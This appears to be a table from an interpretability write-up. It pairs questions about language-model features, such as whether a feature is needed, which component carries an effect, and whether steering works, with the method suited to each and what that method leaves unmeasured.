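| Does the model need the feature for a task? | Ablation scored on the task, with matched random controls | Effects on later predictions that the task doesn't score |
| Is the feature enough to produce a behavior? | Swapping in its value from another sentence | Evidence that the model was using the feature in the original text |
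| Which component carries the effect? | Ablation with that component held at its original output | The later positions where there is an effect to explain |
| Which of thousands of features are worth ablating? | Gradient times strength, for a signed task score | A check on the chosen features that covers every possible next word |
| Does the feature promote a particular word? | The change in that word's score | Whether later predictions depend on the word having occurred |
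| Does the feature redirect attention? | Query and key calculations, confirmed by ablation | Whether the redirected attention changes any prediction |
| Which parts together are enough for a task? | A learned ranking | Effects of one part on text outside the task |
| Will amplifying the feature steer the model's writing? | Steering, with a judgment of the finished text | Possibly a better way to choose features, though nobody seems to have tested it |
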